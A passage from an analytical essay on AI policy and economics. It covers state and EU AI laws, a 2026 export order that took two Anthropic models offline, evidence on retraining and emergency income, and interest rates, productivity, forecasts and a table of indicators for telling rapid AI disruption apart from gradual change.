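State laws can have national effects because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their rules a de facto national standard. In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would set a uniform standard. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

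Even when a law takes only one or two years, which is fast, AI can change a lot in that time. New York's RAISE Act was still not in force 20 months after legislators introduced it, and over those months METR's time horizon for the best models grew from about one hour to 27 hours.

These laws also barely address AI's effects on wages, tax revenue and elections. The three state laws mainly require a few rich companies to publish documents and report dangers, which costs taxpayers almost nothing. The EU act goes further by regulating AI intended to screen job applicants or sway voters. Separately, more than twenty American states restrict deepfakes in elections. But none of the four laws would replace lost wages or tax revenue.

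For taxes, older cases are a better guide. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939 and over 40 million in 1945, because Congress lowered the income threshold during the war and made employers deduct the tax from wages. India first proposed a national goods and services tax in 2006, in peacetime, and did not introduce it until 2017. A government can rebuild much of its tax system within six years if nearly everyone agrees there is an emergency. Without that agreement, Korinek's worry about slow institutions looks justified.

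### An order that took effect in a day

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

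Officials worried that a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, would let people use Fable to find and exploit software flaws. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, although two days earlier the company had called for a power to block dangerous models (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). The department let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days.

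The department could act this quickly because it needed only to send a letter to one company, under a 2018 law. It is unclear whether that law allows such an order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it a novel claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* notes that Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time over a separate blacklisting. A power that one official can use overnight is valuable in an emergency, but it is also easy to use against a company the government dislikes.

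The episode is good evidence that a government can stop the sale of a dangerous model, but not that it can prevent job losses. A letter to one company would not stop thousands of employers from cutting jobs with tools they already have.

Agreements between countries have been weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a nonbinding text in which they promise outside testing where appropriate but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, but his request is not binding either.

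Governments can bring a binding treaty into force within a few years. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. But only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, and they could develop substitutes.

### What retraining achieves

Most of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues supported retraining workers displaced by AI, but experiments suggest that ordinary retraining programs are unlikely to help much.

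In the late 1980s the US government chose at random which of about 20,000 applicants to offer places in its main training program. Over 30 months, the offer raised women's earnings by about 10% and men's by about 5%. Young people who had left school gained nothing. An experiment that began in 2011 involved more than 30,000 job seekers. Those who could see a counselor earned more than those who couldn't, but adding money for training made no measurable difference within 30 months. Many people who were refused the money found training elsewhere, so the experiment probably understates what training can do.

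Programs that prepare people for jobs in one industry have done much better. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised earnings by more than 10%, and by over 30% in the best cases. These programs work closely with employers and screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results might not hold if they expanded to millions of people. Some also teach computer support, which AI may soon be able to do.

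Most people in these trials had been earning little, whereas AI may displace well-paid professionals. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that, years later, long-serving workers who had lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less. In a non-experimental study of displaced workers in Washington State, the same researchers estimated that a year at a community college raised men's earnings by about 9%. At that rate, a man whose pay had dropped from $60,000 to $45,000 would regain about $4,000 of the $15,000 he had lost.

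Training also helps little without vacancies. In 235 local labor markets in France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied how many educated young job seekers received help finding work. Those who got help found jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI left a city with 1,000 vacancies and 5,000 unemployed office workers, training all 5,000 would mostly change who got the 1,000 jobs.

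The evidence for wage insurance, which Amodei proposes, is more encouraging. An American program topped up the pay of people aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition and taken lower-paid work. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below that age. Those with the insurance went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, though this policy, too, can only help people who find a new job.

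### Emergency income in 2020

When the pandemic left millions of people unable to find work, governments paid them directly. The US Congress passed its main relief law on March 27, 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The first payments of up to $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts about two weeks later, and by early June the tax agency had sent about 159 million payments.

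Governments were fastest where they already had good records. The American tax agency had many people's bank details from earlier refunds. Britain announced on March 20 that it would pay 80% of the wages of staff who were temporarily sent home. It could take applications a month later because employers already reported wages to the tax office every payday.

State unemployment offices in the US had much older systems. The $600 weekly supplement was the same for everyone partly because many state computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, so most recipients were entitled to more than they had earned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from the unemployment programs. An office that has to build a payment system during a crisis will probably waste a lot of money.

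Job losses from AI would be harder to respond to than those of 2020, because their cause would be less clear. In 2020 everyone knew that the pandemic had closed the restaurants, and the Senate passed the relief law by 96 votes to 0. Economists still disagree about whether AI explains the fall in hiring of young people. If AI displaced people over several years, senators might never all agree at the same time that there was an emergency.

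Congress also borrowed the money, assuming that people would soon be back at work, and the $600 supplement lasted only four months. Paying it to the 19 million people in the earlier example of lasting job losses would cost nearly $600 billion a year indefinitely.

Emergency support has proved much harder to make permanent than to start. In March 2021 Congress voted for monthly payments to most parents, which began in July and helped bring child poverty to a record low. They ended in December because the Senate could not agree to extend them.

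Congress could decide in advance when support should begin. It has done this before: since 1970, a federal program has automatically lengthened unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. But people who have never had a job usually can't claim these benefits, so the program would do little for graduates who can't find a first one. So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring of beginners more than it has caused layoffs.

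## Measurements that would tell the positions apart

An automatic trigger works only if legislators tie it to a number that the competing views predict will take different values, and that is available while a government can still act on it.

Suppose a minister thinks rapid disruption and normal technology are equally likely. A result with a 60% chance under rapid disruption and a 20% chance under normal technology should raise the minister's estimate for rapid disruption from 50% to 75% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2)). A result with a 90% chance under both should leave the estimate at 50%, even if it is widely reported.

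Few numbers meet both conditions. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each of his four stages with a type of evidence. Benchmarks (standard tests) measure invention. "Uplift studies", which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure adaptation. The two sides disagree most about the economic statistics, which arrive last, and hardly at all about benchmark scores, which arrive within days of a model's release.

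In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies. One is whether simple scaling laws still predict how well models perform. If they do, he would count that as a sign of continuity. But Amodei uses the same laws to forecast powerful AI by 2028, so this test can't distinguish the two positions. A better test is whether labor markets, schools and the law adapt within years or AI overwhelms them within months, though Makrehchi gives no number that would settle it.

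Real-world trials fall between benchmarks and economic statistics. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to step in for one. The trial gave early warning that AI could flood the store with junk apps, though it couldn't show how many people would use AI that way.

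### What both sides expect before 2029

In July 2025, Kapoor and an AI 2027 co-author spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they found none. That November, three AI 2027 co-authors and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

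They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They think AI could beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

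An ordinary-looking economy in 2028 would therefore count very little against either side, though the AI 2027 team agreed to this "only barely". In late 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years.

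Both sides agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the essay appeared. People chose the problem and set up the agents, so the prediction may still hold on a strict reading of "independently". Even so, both sides seem to have underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics.

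The authors also agree on policy. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may act against its developers' intentions. They want independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

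Both sides agree that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. This is their most important agreement for measurement, because such a burst is the event most likely to show early which view is right, and outsiders might not see it. Both therefore want companies to quickly publish information about their models' abilities and any safety incidents.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

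William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, looked for signs of a much larger change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20% a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If replacement is hard, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and slow-growing inputs such as labor hold the economy back. If replacement is easy, they spend a growing share on it. The growth rate is then roughly:

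*capital's share of income × growth in effective capital + labor's share × growth in labor*

"Effective capital" combines the amount of equipment with its quality. If it grows by 10% a year and the workforce stays the same size, the economy grows by 4% a year when capital's share of income is 40%, and by 8% when it is 80%. Faster growth also allows more investment in equipment, which raises growth further. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

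He tested six predictions on American data that ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but they are over a century from dominating it |
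| Productivity is speeding up outside the computer industry | No |

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should have become unexpectedly productive, but that didn't happen across the economy. Nordhaus also looked at 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found that people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest. This fits the argument that slow-improving tasks hold back the rest.

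His tests are good evidence that explosive growth wasn't near in 2015. They are weaker evidence about 2036, because he extended past trends in a straight line while his own model predicts a curve. In his simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, and most of the acceleration comes near the end.

Society could also be disrupted at growth rates far below 20%. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages eventually soar even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, whereas in Korinek's model, wages collapse once AI can do every task. Labor's share would fall in both cases, so a decline can show that capital is replacing workers but not whether workers are getting poorer.

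### What interest rates can reveal

Bond prices change every day and depend on what investors expect decades ahead, so they might give earlier warning than economic statistics. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in 2040, and they have no reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone.

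In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the yearly risk of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI as causing growth above 30% a year. Even a 10% chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise that year's expected growth from 2% to 4.8%, and the interest rate from 3% to 5.8%.

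Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates had tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In an earlier forum post, they had noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. They don't recommend using share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, so good news about AI could push share prices up or down.

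Interest rates have risen since, but AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the *natural rate*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates put it about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. They found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. They call the rise a puzzle, and warn that their data cover only a few years and their estimates are imprecise.

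Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that interest rates fell around AI releases. Across 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, yields on long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

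On the simple theory, good news about AI must have led investors to expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people who save most of their income, and their savings would push interest rates down. Investors may also think AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

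The effect may also depend on who can use the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields moved in the opposite direction after releases of models that anyone can download. The overall effect of AI on interest rates may therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest.

Economists disagree about the theory too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brought things that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia, people might save more to afford them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which those who are rich when AI arrives get most of its benefits. In this model, people compete for wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates up even though many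 expect to lose.

Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr thinks AI will raise the natural rate because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which implies lower rates. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that bond investors may finally be responding to AI companies' spending plans. However, this spending could raise rates even if AI spread as slowly as electricity did.

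A change of one point in either direction therefore can't tell the views apart. A rise of five points or more, not explained by a debt crisis or a surge in inflation, would be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary.

### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave of LEAP's expert survey (May 19 to June 10, 2026), experts forecast how a world of slow AI progress would differ from one of rapid progress. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

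| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe this century | About 30% | 67% |

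Cybercrime losses would be hard to interpret as a sign of AI progress, even though the FBI publishes them every year and the forecasts for 2031 differ by half. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. Losses of $70 billion would therefore be weak evidence of rapid progress, since growth would have slowed. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

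In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, which is too late to serve governments as a warning. The reasons behind the forecasts are more useful. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything so deadly happened.

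The results of such surveys depend heavily on definitions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which defined catastrophe differently, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. If it happens, experts and superforecasters think it is equally likely to come before or after 2035, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. For experts, this implies about a 31% chance of the event by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

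Such an event wouldn't distinguish between the positions, though it might change public opinion. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to cause serious harm.

The forecast about democracy is more directly related to disruption. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. A country usually takes years to lose its democracy, and AI would rarely be the only cause, so these classifications would provide late and ambiguous evidence of disruption by AI.

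Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 didn't count, because the models had already been released. If officials confirm VandeHei's report that the US government has privately blocked several models before release, that might settle the question years early.

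### Ten measures to watch

The next table covers ten measures. Each forecast cell gives a value for 2030, then one for 2036, unless it states another year. A dagger (†) marks values from a named forecast or proposal. The other values are inferences that nobody quoted here has endorsed.

| Measure | Latest value | Rapid disruption | Gradual erosion | Normal technology | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
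| US working hours in which people use AI | About 4% (late 2024) | 40%; 70% | 20%; 50% | 18%†; 30% | Light use counts the same as heavy use |
| Growth in total factor productivity, five-year average | About 1% a year | 2%†; 3% | 1%; 2% | 1%; 1.5% | Recessions and later revisions |
| Labor share | 55–60%, depending on the definition | Down 4 points; down 12 | Down 2 points; down 8 | Down 2 points; down 5 | It was falling before modern AI |
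| Labor force participation rate | 62.6% (early 2025) | 59.1%†; 58% | 62%; 60% | 62%; 61% | Aging and immigration |
| Unemployment | Below 5% | Over 10%†; over 10% | 5%; 7% | 5%; 5% | Recessions; people who stop looking for work |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | Over 35%; over 50% | 25%; 40% | Under 25%; under 25% | The payroll data overrepresent large firms |
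| Share of federal revenue from taxes on work | About 67% (2024) | 63%; under 50% | 66%; 58% | 67%; 65% | New tariffs or tax cuts |
| Share of AI research done without human steering | About 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind (October 2026) | Over 50%†; nearly all | Under 50%; most | Under 50%; under 50% | Companies count their own work, and code is only part of research |
| Time needed to patch the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported | 3.5 years (November 2026) | Over 3 years; over 3 years | No clear prediction | Under 1 year; under 3 months | Many reports may not need a patch |
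| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | $21 billion (2025) | $70 billion in 2031† | No clear prediction | $46 billion in 2031† | Inflation; more victims reporting |

Of the marked values, the 18% for working hours is LEAP's median forecast. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports the productivity figure, which is what economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues give the participation figure. The unemployment figure is the low end of Amodei's forecast, and the 50% for AI research is one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest. The cybercrime figures come from LEAP's experts, with their slow-progress scenario used to represent normal technology. Most economists expect milder effects than Korinek or Amodei do, so the economists' figures are a minimum for rapid disruption.

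The normal-technology column contains more guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe particular years, because they think people's choices can still lead to very different futures. But when asked about 2027, they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it will look much like 2025. Most of the column extends present trends. Labor's share, for example, keeps falling by half a point a year, roughly as it did in Nordhaus's data after 2000. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates either, so most gradual-erosion values stay close to normal technology in 2030 and fall between the other two views in 2036.

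The best early measure is the share of AI research done without human steering. Rapid self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit would threaten their view, would raise this share before it affected jobs. The latest figure is from October 2026, when Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Outside auditors would have to collect such figures in the same way at every leading company to make them comparable.

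The employment gap for young workers is the most useful economic measure because payroll firms can update it every month. It grew by 4 points in the year to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 35% in 2030. If it levels off below 25%, the argument that AI is closing off office careers will look much weaker.

Labor force participation in 2030 would be a less informative measure. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists gave a 10% chance that it would be above 62.3% that year even if AI progress were rapid. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ more clearly by 2050, but that is too late to help anyone prepare.

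The patching measure could support a different position from the other measures. If patching remained slow while employment held steady, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about jobs but too hopeful about security. Testing the gradual-erosion view requires measures that nobody publishes yet, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

### When the data arrive too late

Productivity statistics are slow to show a change because they vary so much from year to year. Suppose annual growth in total factor productivity typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points. If AI raised the average from 1% to 2% in 2028, economists would need about nine years of data to be reasonably sure that the rise wasn't chance. That would take until around 2037, after the start of the ten-to-twenty-year window considered here.

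Even a clear rise might not be extraordinary. Karger and colleagues point out that the internet boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points, and that growth averaged around 2% after the Second World War. A rise to 1.6% would therefore fit the normal-technology view.

A government could act when several weaker signals appear together instead of waiting for a single strong one. If each of ten measures has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold by accident, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, but only a 7% chance that at least three will. A rule that requires three would therefore rarely give a false alarm. But this assumes that the measures move independently, and in a recession unemployment, participation and youth employment get worse together.

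### How a financial slump could confuse the picture

A recession that starts in the AI industry would be especially confusing. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, to about 12% below its October record. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Investors worried about how AI companies were financing their spending and whether it would pay off.

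Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion in bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also said share prices were still high on some measures, despite the recent falls.

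If data center construction ended, the direct effect on the economy might be modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying rise in share prices. A credit crisis could do much more damage, as one did in 2008.

A slump could look like displacement by AI. Companies usually stop entry-level hiring first when sales fall, so the employment gap might widen if technology and finance firms suffered most. Some employers would also blame AI for layoffs caused by debt. A slump could hide displacement too, since economists might blame the recession for the loss of jobs that AI had permanently taken over. It could also delay displacement if companies could no longer afford to reorganize their work around AI.

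Falling share prices don't show that a technology has failed. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to nearly half in 2007. Investors who expected quick profits were wrong, and so were people who concluded from the crash that the internet would change little.

Output per worker helps to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by falling sales. If a firm's sales and staff both fall by 4%, its output per worker stays the same. If AI replaces 4% of the staff and sales hold steady, output per worker rises by about 4%. But this measure can mislead for a year or two, because in a recession firms sometimes cut staff faster than their sales fall, as many American firms did in 2009.

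Employment after a recession would be a better test of whether AI is causing job losses than employment during one. Suppose a recession began in 2027 and sales had returned to their earlier level by 2030. If employment had recovered in restaurants and construction but not in accounting, law and programming, AI would be a likely cause. If it had recovered in all of them, the recession would explain most of the losses. Statistical agencies can make that comparison only if they start recording which firms use AI, and for what, before the recession begins.
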